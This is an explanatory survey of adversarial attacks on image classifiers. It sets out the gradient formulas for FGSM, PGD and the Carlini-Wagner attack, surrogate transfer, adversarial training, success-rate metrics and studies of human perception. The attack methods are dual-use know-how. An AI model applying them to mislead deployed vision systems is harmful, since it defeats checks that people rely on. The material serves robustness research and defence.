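# Surrogate models and imperceptible perturbations in attacks on image classifiers

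## What an attack on an image classifier needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label, such as "washer" or "sled dog". An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen change so that a model misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such inputs in 2013. Researchers have since produced them for many kinds of classifier, often with changes that a person would not notice.

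The change to the image, or perturbation, has to be chosen to mislead the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. To find the right perturbation, an attacker usually has to compute how the model's output responds to each pixel, which requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access to the target model, the classifier to be misled, can do the computation on another model, called the surrogate. The attack then works only if the perturbation made on the surrogate also misleads the target.

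### From pixels to a label

A colour picture is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of its red, green and blue. Inception v3, a classifier used in many attack papers, takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so its input is a list of 268,203 numbers. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the classifier as a chain of functions. Most of the network, written $Z$, turns the image $x$ into one raw score per class, called a logit. The final function, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest probability. For example, if the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1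 for fox, the softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the label is cat.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose correct label $y$ is known. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. If the picture does show a cat, the loss here is 0.17; if the cat's probability fell to 10%, the loss would be 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

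An attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to decide how to adjust the image. The gradient has one entry for each brightness value, giving how much, and in which direction, the loss changes when that value increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes every entry in one backward pass through the network. Without it, an attacker would have to change the values one at a time and run Inception v3 more than 268,000 times to estimate a single gradient.

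### The attack as an optimisation problem

With $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where every value of $x+\delta$ must also remain a legal brightness. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Strictly speaking the attacker wants a wrong label and not a high loss, but a label changes in jumps and gives no hint of which way to go, whereas the loss changes smoothly.

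The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the whole perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets every value rise or fall by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range, and 16/255 allows about 6%. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) treat 16/255 as common practice in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* for 4/255, under 2%, and many attacks look much weaker at that budget.

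The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. It limits the total change but lets the attacker distribute it unevenly. Figures in the two norms are not directly comparable. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value of a 299-by-299 picture has an L2 norm of about 16 on the 0-to-1 scale, while one that turns a single value from black to full brightness has an L2 norm of 1. Units can also differ within a paper. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write $\varepsilon = 8$ for small colour photographs and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for handwritten digits. The first figure is on the 0-to-255 scale and the second on the 0-to-1 scale, so the budget for digits is nearly ten times as large. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm measures perceived similarity perfectly, and only tests on viewers can show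 how much of a given budget people notice.

### Following the gradient

The cheapest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each value in that direction by the maximum allowed. This makes sense under an L-infinity limit, which applies to each value separately, so changing one value less doesn't allow another to change more. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the limit would increase it more.

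In a deep network the line bends, and the gradient at the original image soon goes out of date. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. They called this the basic iterative method; most later papers call it I-FGSM:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\big) \big\}, \qquad x_0 = x .$$

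Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps each pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255.

Suppose one brightness value starts at 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 5, so the value may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The gradient entry is positive, so the first step raises the value to 125. The attacker recomputes the gradient on the altered image, and the entry is still positive. The second step would give 130, so the attacker clips the value to 128. If the entry had turned negative after the first step, the second step would have returned the value to 120. FGSM cannot make this correction because it goes to 128 in a single step. A value that starts at 251 can rise only to 255, whatever the budget. Kurakin and colleagues used ten steps of 1 for a budget of 8.

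Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a more general name for the same loop. The projection step returns the image to the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point inside the budget. For each of five images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. Their experiments do not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that PGD misses.

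Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the budget and raising the loss, they look for the smallest perturbation that puts the image in a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big( \max_{i \ne t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa \Big).$$

The first term is the size of the change. The second is the strongest other class's lead over the chosen class, in logits. In the example above, with dog as the chosen class, the lead is 4 − 2 = 2, and the attack has to reduce it to zero. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the authors search for the smallest value that still produces the wrong label.

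The margin $\kappa$ sets how far the attack continues after that. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack can stop at a tie, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a further slight change may then undo the misclassification. A larger $\kappa$ produces a wider lead but requires a bigger perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to mislead a second, defended model. They chose logits over cross-entropy after testing seven objectives, the worst of which needed about three times as much distortion as the best. The method is slow, and that comparison used 20 trial values of $c$ with 10,000 steps for each. Because saved images hold whole numbers and rounding can affect tiny changes, they rounded the result to the 0-to-255 scale before counting it as a success.

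### Access, aim and transfer

All these formulas assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the target's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the target's outputs, or nothing at all. Outputs can be enough for an attack without a surrogate. The Square attack, for instance, tries random square-shaped changes and uses the target's outputs to decide which to keep, but it has to send the target a great many images.

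An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong class. To make I-FGSM targeted, the attacker replaces the correct class with the chosen one in the loss, then takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it. Targeting is only slightly harder when the attacker has the gradients. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the additional distortion across image sizes in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* and found it modest, and smaller still at higher resolutions.

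A perturbation transfers when it is made on one model and also misleads another. Wang and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on ResNet-50, a standard network, and tested the resulting images on another network, VGG-16. Seven of the nine attacks made ResNet-50 assign more than 98% of the images to the chosen class. On VGG-16, the success rates of those seven ranged from 6.2% to 80.5%.

An attack that works better on the surrogate can work worse on the target. In the same benchmark, with untargeted attacks at 16/255, single-step FGSM misled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of images, while the iterated version, I-FGSM, misled it on 99.6%. On the target, VGG-16, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of images and I-FGSM on 36.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the iterated attack exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does not share.

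### Adversarial training

The best-known defence builds the attack into training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them. On handwritten digits this cut the model's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that a network trained this way at larger budgets can overfit to FGSM's narrow set of perturbations and have no resistance to PGD at all. They wrote the task as two nested problems:

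$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training of the parameters $\theta$ on the images that the attack returns. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current parameters, updates the parameters on the perturbed batch, and repeats.

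Adversarial training takes more computing time and lowers accuracy on clean images. In 2017, Madry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 95.2% on clean images with normal training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, since a better attack may lower it. On ImageNet, which is much harder and has 1,000 classes, the most robust model that Djilani and colleagues tested has a robust accuracy of just under 60% at 4/255.

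### What a success rate counts

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the tested model gets wrong or, for a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. This definition doesn't specify how to treat images that the model got wrong before the attack.

Counting images that were already misclassified inflates an attack's success rate. Suppose a classifier labels 600 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack flips 12 of those 600 while the other 400 stay wrong. The success rate is 41.2% over all 1,000 images but 2% over the 600 that were initially correct. Returning every image unchanged would score 40% by the first measure. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) bases its success rate on the number of correctly classified images. *SoundBreak* (2026), a paper on audio attacks, excludes inputs that the model already got wrong to avoid counting existing errors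 as successes.

Wang and colleagues' formula has no such filter, which affects how to interpret their results for an adversarially trained model. Their 27 gradient-based attacks all score between 39.7% and 49.7% against that model, although the same attacks range from 36.5% to 95.3% on VGG-16. The most likely explanation is that the adversarially trained model mislabels well over a third of the images even without an attack. The paper does not give that model's error rate on clean images, so readers can't subtract it from the scores.

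Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions instead. By that measure, MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that carries momentum from one step to the next, succeeded only 1.68% of the time against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues report 40.6% against theirs. The budgets (4/255 and 16/255) and the models also differ, so the way of counting explains only part of the gap. Counting changed predictions is also odd in that an image that goes from one wrong label to another adds to the score.

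Another convention, used by Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, is to take the examples that mislead the surrogate and measure the share that also mislead the target. If an attack misleads the surrogate on 500 of 1,000 images, and the target on 200 of those 500, it scores 40%, though an attacker who sent all 1,000 to the target might succeed with only 200.

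### When the gradients are missing

An attacker may lack gradients for different reasons. The most obvious is that a company selling access to a classifier returns labels or scores and keeps the parameters secret.

Sometimes the parameters are public but a step in the classifier blocks the gradient computation. For example, a defender might round all brightness values to a few levels before the network receives them. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns zeros and I-FGSM has no direction to move in, even though adversarial examples may still exist. Researchers call gradients obfuscated when they are missing, random or misleading. Some models have no useful gradients to begin with. A decision tree, for instance, compares values with thresholds, so its answer stays constant until a value crosses one.

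A surrogate can get round each of these obstacles. One way to get one is to send images to the target, collect its outputs and train a new network on them. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work that did this to defend their assumption of full access. Using a public model trained for a similar task is easier. Kurakin and colleagues perturbed images without using a phone app's model, printed them, and found that the app mislabelled the printed images.

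The attacker can also modify an existing surrogate. The modifications that Gu and colleagues list include removing some of the surrogate's non-linear functions and giving more weight to certain connections during the backward pass. If only one step in the target blocks the gradient, replacing that step with a smooth approximation may be enough.

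## The first measurements of how small a change is enough

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured how much an image has to change before a neural network mislabels it. A very small change was enough for every network they tried. Networks that had not been used to make the altered images also mislabeled some of them.

### The search for the nearest wrong label

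Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network answer $l$. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they minimised a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{r}\; c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m .$$

The loss here is computed for the wrong label $l$, so lowering it makes the classifier more likely to assign that label. As in Carlini and Wagner's later attack, the constant $c$ balances the two terms, and its value is chosen by line search to give label $l$ with the least distortion.

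For each value of $c$ they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the loss curves. They used the box-constrained version, which also keeps every brightness value between 0 and 1. The procedure would find the true shortest distance if the loss were bowl-shaped. A network's loss has many dips, so the distance the procedure returns is an upper limit on the shortest distance.

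They reported the size of a perturbation as

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x'_i-x_i)^2} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of values in the image. This is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, or roughly the typical change to a single value. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of ImageNet photographs, the average over 64 images was 0.006508, which is about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. AlexNet labelled all the altered pictures in their illustration "ostrich".

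Handwritten MNIST digits needed changes about ten times as large. Fooling a network with two hidden layers of 100 units took an average distortion of 0.058, or about 15 brightness steps. A plain linear classifier took almost the same, 0.062, so depth did not cause the vulnerability. Penalising large weights during training raised the average distortion needed to fool the linear classifier to 0.14, but also raised its error on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

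### Other architectures and other training data

Szegedy and colleagues then tested each network on digits altered to mislead another. Perturbations made to mislead a network with two layers of 200 units also misled the 100-unit network on 20.3% of images and the linear classifier on 38.2%. Random noise of size 0.1, which was larger than those perturbations, did not mislead either layered network on any image.

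Those networks had all learned from the same digits, so they might all have picked up the same quirks of that training set. A further experiment tested this by training networks A and B on one half of the 60,000 training images and network C on the other half. A and C both had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456. The table gives the share of altered test digits that each network misclassified, first with the perturbation at the size the search found (about 0.06) and then with it scaled up to 0.1.

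| Perturbation | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made on A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made on A, stretched | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made on B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made on B, stretched | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made on C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Made on C, stretched | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, perturbations made on a network trained on one set rarely fooled a network trained on the other. The networks already got about 2% of unaltered test digits wrong, so an error rate of 5.9% is a small increase. Stretched perturbations fooled the other network much more often. The search looks for the smallest distortion that works, so the image ends up only just inside the wrong class for the network it was made on, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further out. Moving the image somewhat further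 in the same direction often crosses that boundary too, while adding noise of the same size almost never does.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples do not come merely from overfitting to one model or one set of images. But their transfer tables cover only small networks that classify digits. A distortion of 0.1 is also about 25 brightness steps, far more than was needed to fool AlexNet.

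### The panda and the error rates

The L-BFGS search was too slow to run on large numbers of images, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the single gradient step of FGSM. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After one step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, so each pixel value changed by about one brightness step.

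They gave no error rate for ImageNet. A later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), reported an error rate of about 63–69% for an ImageNet classifier under FGSM, with the maximum change per pixel ranging from 2 to 32 brightness steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates on smaller images. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a linear softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% with 97.6% confidence. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%, with 96.6% confidence in the wrong labels.

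These budgets are much larger than the one used for the panda image. A change of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps. The paper defends it by noting that MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so people can still read them easily. The CIFAR-10 figure is on another scale because the images were preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

Averaging several models gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and averaged their outputs. The combined model's error rate was 91.1% on perturbations designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% on perturbations designed against only one.

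### The linearity argument

Many researchers had assumed that adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough. A linear classifier computes its score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, then

$$w^{\top}(x+\eta) = w^{\top}x + w^{\top}\eta .$$

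The attacker wants to make $w^{\top}\eta$ as large as possible without changing any value by more than $\varepsilon$. The best choice is to add $\varepsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtract $\varepsilon$ from every value with a negative weight. With $n$ values and an average weight size of $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker changes each value by one brightness step, 1/255, each change shifts the score by about 0.00004. When every change has the same sign as its weight, the shifts add up to 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. When the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015.

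For a two-class classifier that turns its score into a probability, a shift of 5.9 in the score can change the predicted class. A score of −3 means a probability of about 5%. Adding 5.9 to the score raises the probability to about 95%, whereas adding 0.015 leaves it at about 5%. The perturbations that produce these two shifts have the same L-infinity and L2 norms.

The calculation also explains why training on noise fails as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits after randomly changing each pixel value by up to 0.25, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise. Random changes rarely align with the weights, so the training data seldom includes the perturbations that cause errors.

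However, the shift grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average magnitude of the weights stays constant as the image grows. If the weights shrank in proportion, a larger image would be no easier to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model that distinguished threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

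"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" extended the argument to deep networks because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. In one maxout network, the logits changed almost linearly with $\varepsilon$ along the FGSM direction, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. The radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model, responds only to inputs close to stored examples. It misclassified 55.4% of its FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

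Goodfellow and colleagues also used linearity to explain transfer. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from that data, so a direction that misleads one network tends to mislead the others. To test this, they made adversarial digits on a maxout network and looked at the cases where a second model was also wrong. A linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network in 84.6% of those cases, and an RBF network did so in 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity does not explain every shared mistake, and later work has offered other explanations.

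### Where the argument fails for deep networks

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, repeating the FGSM step with a freshly computed gradient doubled the success rate against ResNet-50. Repetition would gain nothing in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, so the network's response must be quite nonlinear within a change of 16 brightness levels.

The survey's ImageNet figures are also hard to reconcile with a linear score, which would shift sixteen times as far at a budget of 32 as at a budget of 2. The error rate rose by only about six percentage points between those budgets.

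The linear formula can also overestimate the damage. It suggests a training penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied such a penalty to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck with more than 5% error on the training digits. But adversarial training gave good results at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a hundred times larger.

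A network with a hidden layer and enough units can keep its score constant around each training image and still give different classes different scores, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, but a linear model cannot. Adversarially trained networks also use much the same nearly linear components as ordinary ones, yet they resist attacks far better. The linearity argument therefore explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it cannot predict how small a change is enough to make a given deep network misclassify an image.

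### Shorter distances, 2015 to 2017

Over the next few years, better search methods found smaller perturbations that changed the label. *DeepFool* (2015) treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the nearest point where the label would change, moves there, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of about 0.2% of the image's norm. The paper also warns that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness. A poor search overestimates the distance to the nearest label change, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

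Carlini and Wagner then found perturbations two to ten times smaller than those of earlier attacks. They could make Inception v3 give an image any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. An 8-bit image allows no smaller change to a value, so later attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers could hardly reduce the L-infinity size of the perturbation any further.

Those searches compute a new perturbation for every image. In 2016 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would change the labels of many images. They went through a set of training images, added a small correction for each one that the network still labelled as before, and kept the total within a size limit. The perturbation for each network changed no pixel value by more than 10 brightness steps, and it changed the labels of roughly 78% to 94% of new images,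 depending on the network.

### From shortest distances to robust accuracy

Researchers now usually fix a budget and report robust accuracy, which can be calculated from the smallest perturbation that misleads the model on each image. Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that mislead it are 1, 3, 6 and 12 brightness steps. Its robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 4/255 and 25% at 8/255.

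Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting the whole curve that shows the share of images a model still classifies correctly at each budget. Any one search gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the model, so they use a pool of seven search methods and keep the shortest distance found for each image. The curves of two models can cross, so the more robust model at one budget may be the less robust at another. When they varied the L-infinity budget, all ten ImageNet models in their comparison moved by at least two places in the ranking.

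Most published figures still come from a single budget and from AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD and the Square attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended models. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) attributes the model to Bartoldson and still ranks it first. The model's developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data.

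*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four adversarially trained networks on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations at 4/255. The most accurate, a large transformer called Swin-L, classified 79.7% of the images correctly when they were unaltered and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

| Model | Images and budget | Unaltered | Under AutoAttack | Source |
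|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| Best model, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-101 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |

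The attack still makes the best CIFAR-10 model mislabel about a fifth of the images it would otherwise label correctly. The share is similar for Swin-L on ImageNet, at half the budget.

These lists probably omit a higher ImageNet result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) reports beating the previous record by 11.4 percentage points with a very large network trained on the DataComp-1B image collection. If the earlier record was just under 60%, the new one is about 71%.

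Large undefended models remain easy to mislead. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of one vision model, the largest with 300 million parameters, on finding matching pictures in a photo collection. At a budget of only 3/255, every attack tried reduced the search scores of all three to below 1.6%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones to measure how much accuracy on ordinary images is lost by making a model robust. The best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 11 points above the best defended models in its table. Part of that difference comes from the undefended models' better architectures. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, defended models score on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

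Some published robust accuracies have later fallen under better attacks. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading CIFAR-10 model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, a figure that Bunzel still uses. An attack adapted to the modification reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, lower than that of the model it was meant to improve. Another defence on RobustBench added a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network and scored 71.28%. Its robust accuracy dropped to 64.20% when the evaluation also included perturbations made using the original network as a surrogate.

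## What people see in the altered images

Papers on adversarial examples often call the perturbations imperceptible. The word can mean that people cannot tell an image has changed, that they still name its content correctly, or that the change does not influence their judgement. A perturbation can be imperceptible in one of these senses but not another. For example, everyone who sees an altered photograph of a dog may notice that it looks grainy and still call it a dog.

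The usual definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to the image to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that if it did, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because changing what someone calls an image means changing what they perceive.

### Spotting an alteration

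Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured how often people notice perturbations of different sizes. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and showed each of them 50 pictures, made from ten photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels. Each photograph appeared in five versions: the original and copies perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two standard networks, ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. Participants said whether each picture looked perturbed.

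People almost always missed the smallest perturbations and did poorly at 2/255. They identified a majority of the perturbed images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255 may be too noticeable for a fully successful attack, and that resistance to smaller perturbations deserves more attention than it gets.

The study probably overstates how often people would notice a perturbation unprompted, because its participants knew what to look for. Before they started, the researchers showed them an original next to a picture perturbed at 8/255, then another original next to one perturbed at 1/255. Someone scrolling past a photograph has seen no such examples and has no reason to be suspicious. Seeing the same bird five times also helped participants, since they could compare versions from memory.

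A detection rate also means little without the rate of false alarms, because a viewer who calls every picture perturbed detects all the perturbed ones. In the bird study, that viewer would have been right about 40 of the 50 pictures. But flagging pictures indiscriminately would have raised the detection rate at every budget, and people rarely flagged the pictures at 1/255, so it cannot explain the 80% detection rate at 8/255.

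Observers can also be given the original image for comparison. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) showed 35 people pairs of images side by side for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical. Each pair contained an ImageNet photograph and either an identical copy or an adversarial version. Half of the adversarial versions came from ordinary targeted I-FGSM and half from a variant designed to hide the changes.

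The variant relies on the fact that noise is easier to see on a clear sky than on gravel. For each pixel, it calculates the entropy of the grey levels in the surrounding patch:

$$S = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b ,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of nearby pixels with grey level $b$. An evenly grey patch has an entropy of zero, and more varied patches have higher values. The attack then takes its usual steps towards the chosen class $t$, but only where the entropy exceeds a threshold:

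$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\mathcal{E} \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

The map $\mathcal{E}$ is 1 in the busy regions and 0 elsewhere. Both attacks changed the image in steps of about one brightness level until Inception v3 assigned 99% confidence to the wrong class. Neither attack had a small limit on the size of the change, so the study compares how visible the attacks are at the same confidence, however large a change each one needs.

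People called pairs with ordinary adversarial perturbations identical less than half the time, and pairs with hidden perturbations identical more than half the time. They almost always recognised truly identical pairs. In a statistical test by Göpfert and colleagues, people called the pairs with hidden perturbations identical significantly less often than the truly identical pairs, so they noticed some of the hidden changes. This contradicts the researchers' own conclusion that viewers do not perceive the hidden perturbations as a difference.

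*IAP* (2025), a paper on attacks that change only a small patch of the image, reports a much larger effect of careful placement. Its 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and most already knew about adversarial examples. They saw a clean and an altered image side by side and could answer that both looked clean. They picked out the altered image in 94.5% of pairs when the patch came from a standard attack, and in 4.2% when the attack selected the location and the changes to make the patch less visible. Without the option to call both images clean, viewers who saw no difference would have had to guess, and would have been right about half the time.

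Some attacks set no limit on pixel changes but are designed to make the result look natural. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six of them, three that change an image's colours and three that use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. After passing checks of colour vision and comprehension, 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

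Most studies look for a significant difference between real and altered images, but a small study may miss a difference that exists. Fazlija and colleagues therefore counted an attack as imperceptible only if the data showed that the average ratings of real and altered images were within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed this test by a wide margin. The least noticeable, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, against +0.59 for the real images in the same experiment. The most noticeable, Natural Color Fool, averaged −1.69, against +1.03 for the real images.

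The target model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which takes larger changes to mislead than an ordinary network does. Natural Color Fool misled it on 92% of images and AdvPP on 8%. Across the six attacks, how often an attack misled the model did not correspond to how visible its changes were to people.

### Naming what the image shows

People usually still recognise the object in a perturbed photograph. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues found that participants made few errors classifying single images perturbed at 16/255. At 32/255, with unlimited time to decide between cat and dog, 50 participants misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images, compared with 8.9% of images with the same perturbations turned upside down.

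Perturbations more easily change what people see when an image is very small. CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the attacked CIFAR-10 images that still misled their best adversarially trained model under AutoAttack at 8/255. From a small study with human raters, they estimated that about 10% of all the attacked test images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer agreed that one altered photograph of a horse showed a horse.

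If people agree with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked images, a model with human-level vision would also score about 90%. The best score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71%, is then closer to the maximum than a comparison with 100% suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and also found that robust accuracy levelled off near 90%.

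The images that confused people came from attacks on an adversarially trained network, and the choice of network matters a great deal. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran PGD on four versions of ResNet-50. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Participants recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

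At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had little effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the brief exposure does not explain the result.

Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people toward a category of their choice. When a perturbation was aimed at a particular animal, people picked that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending a real picture of the intended animal into the original, until the change reached the same L2 size, had no measurable effect. A perturbation of this size can therefore alter what people see only if it is well chosen, and the adversarially trained networks were an effective way to find such perturbations.

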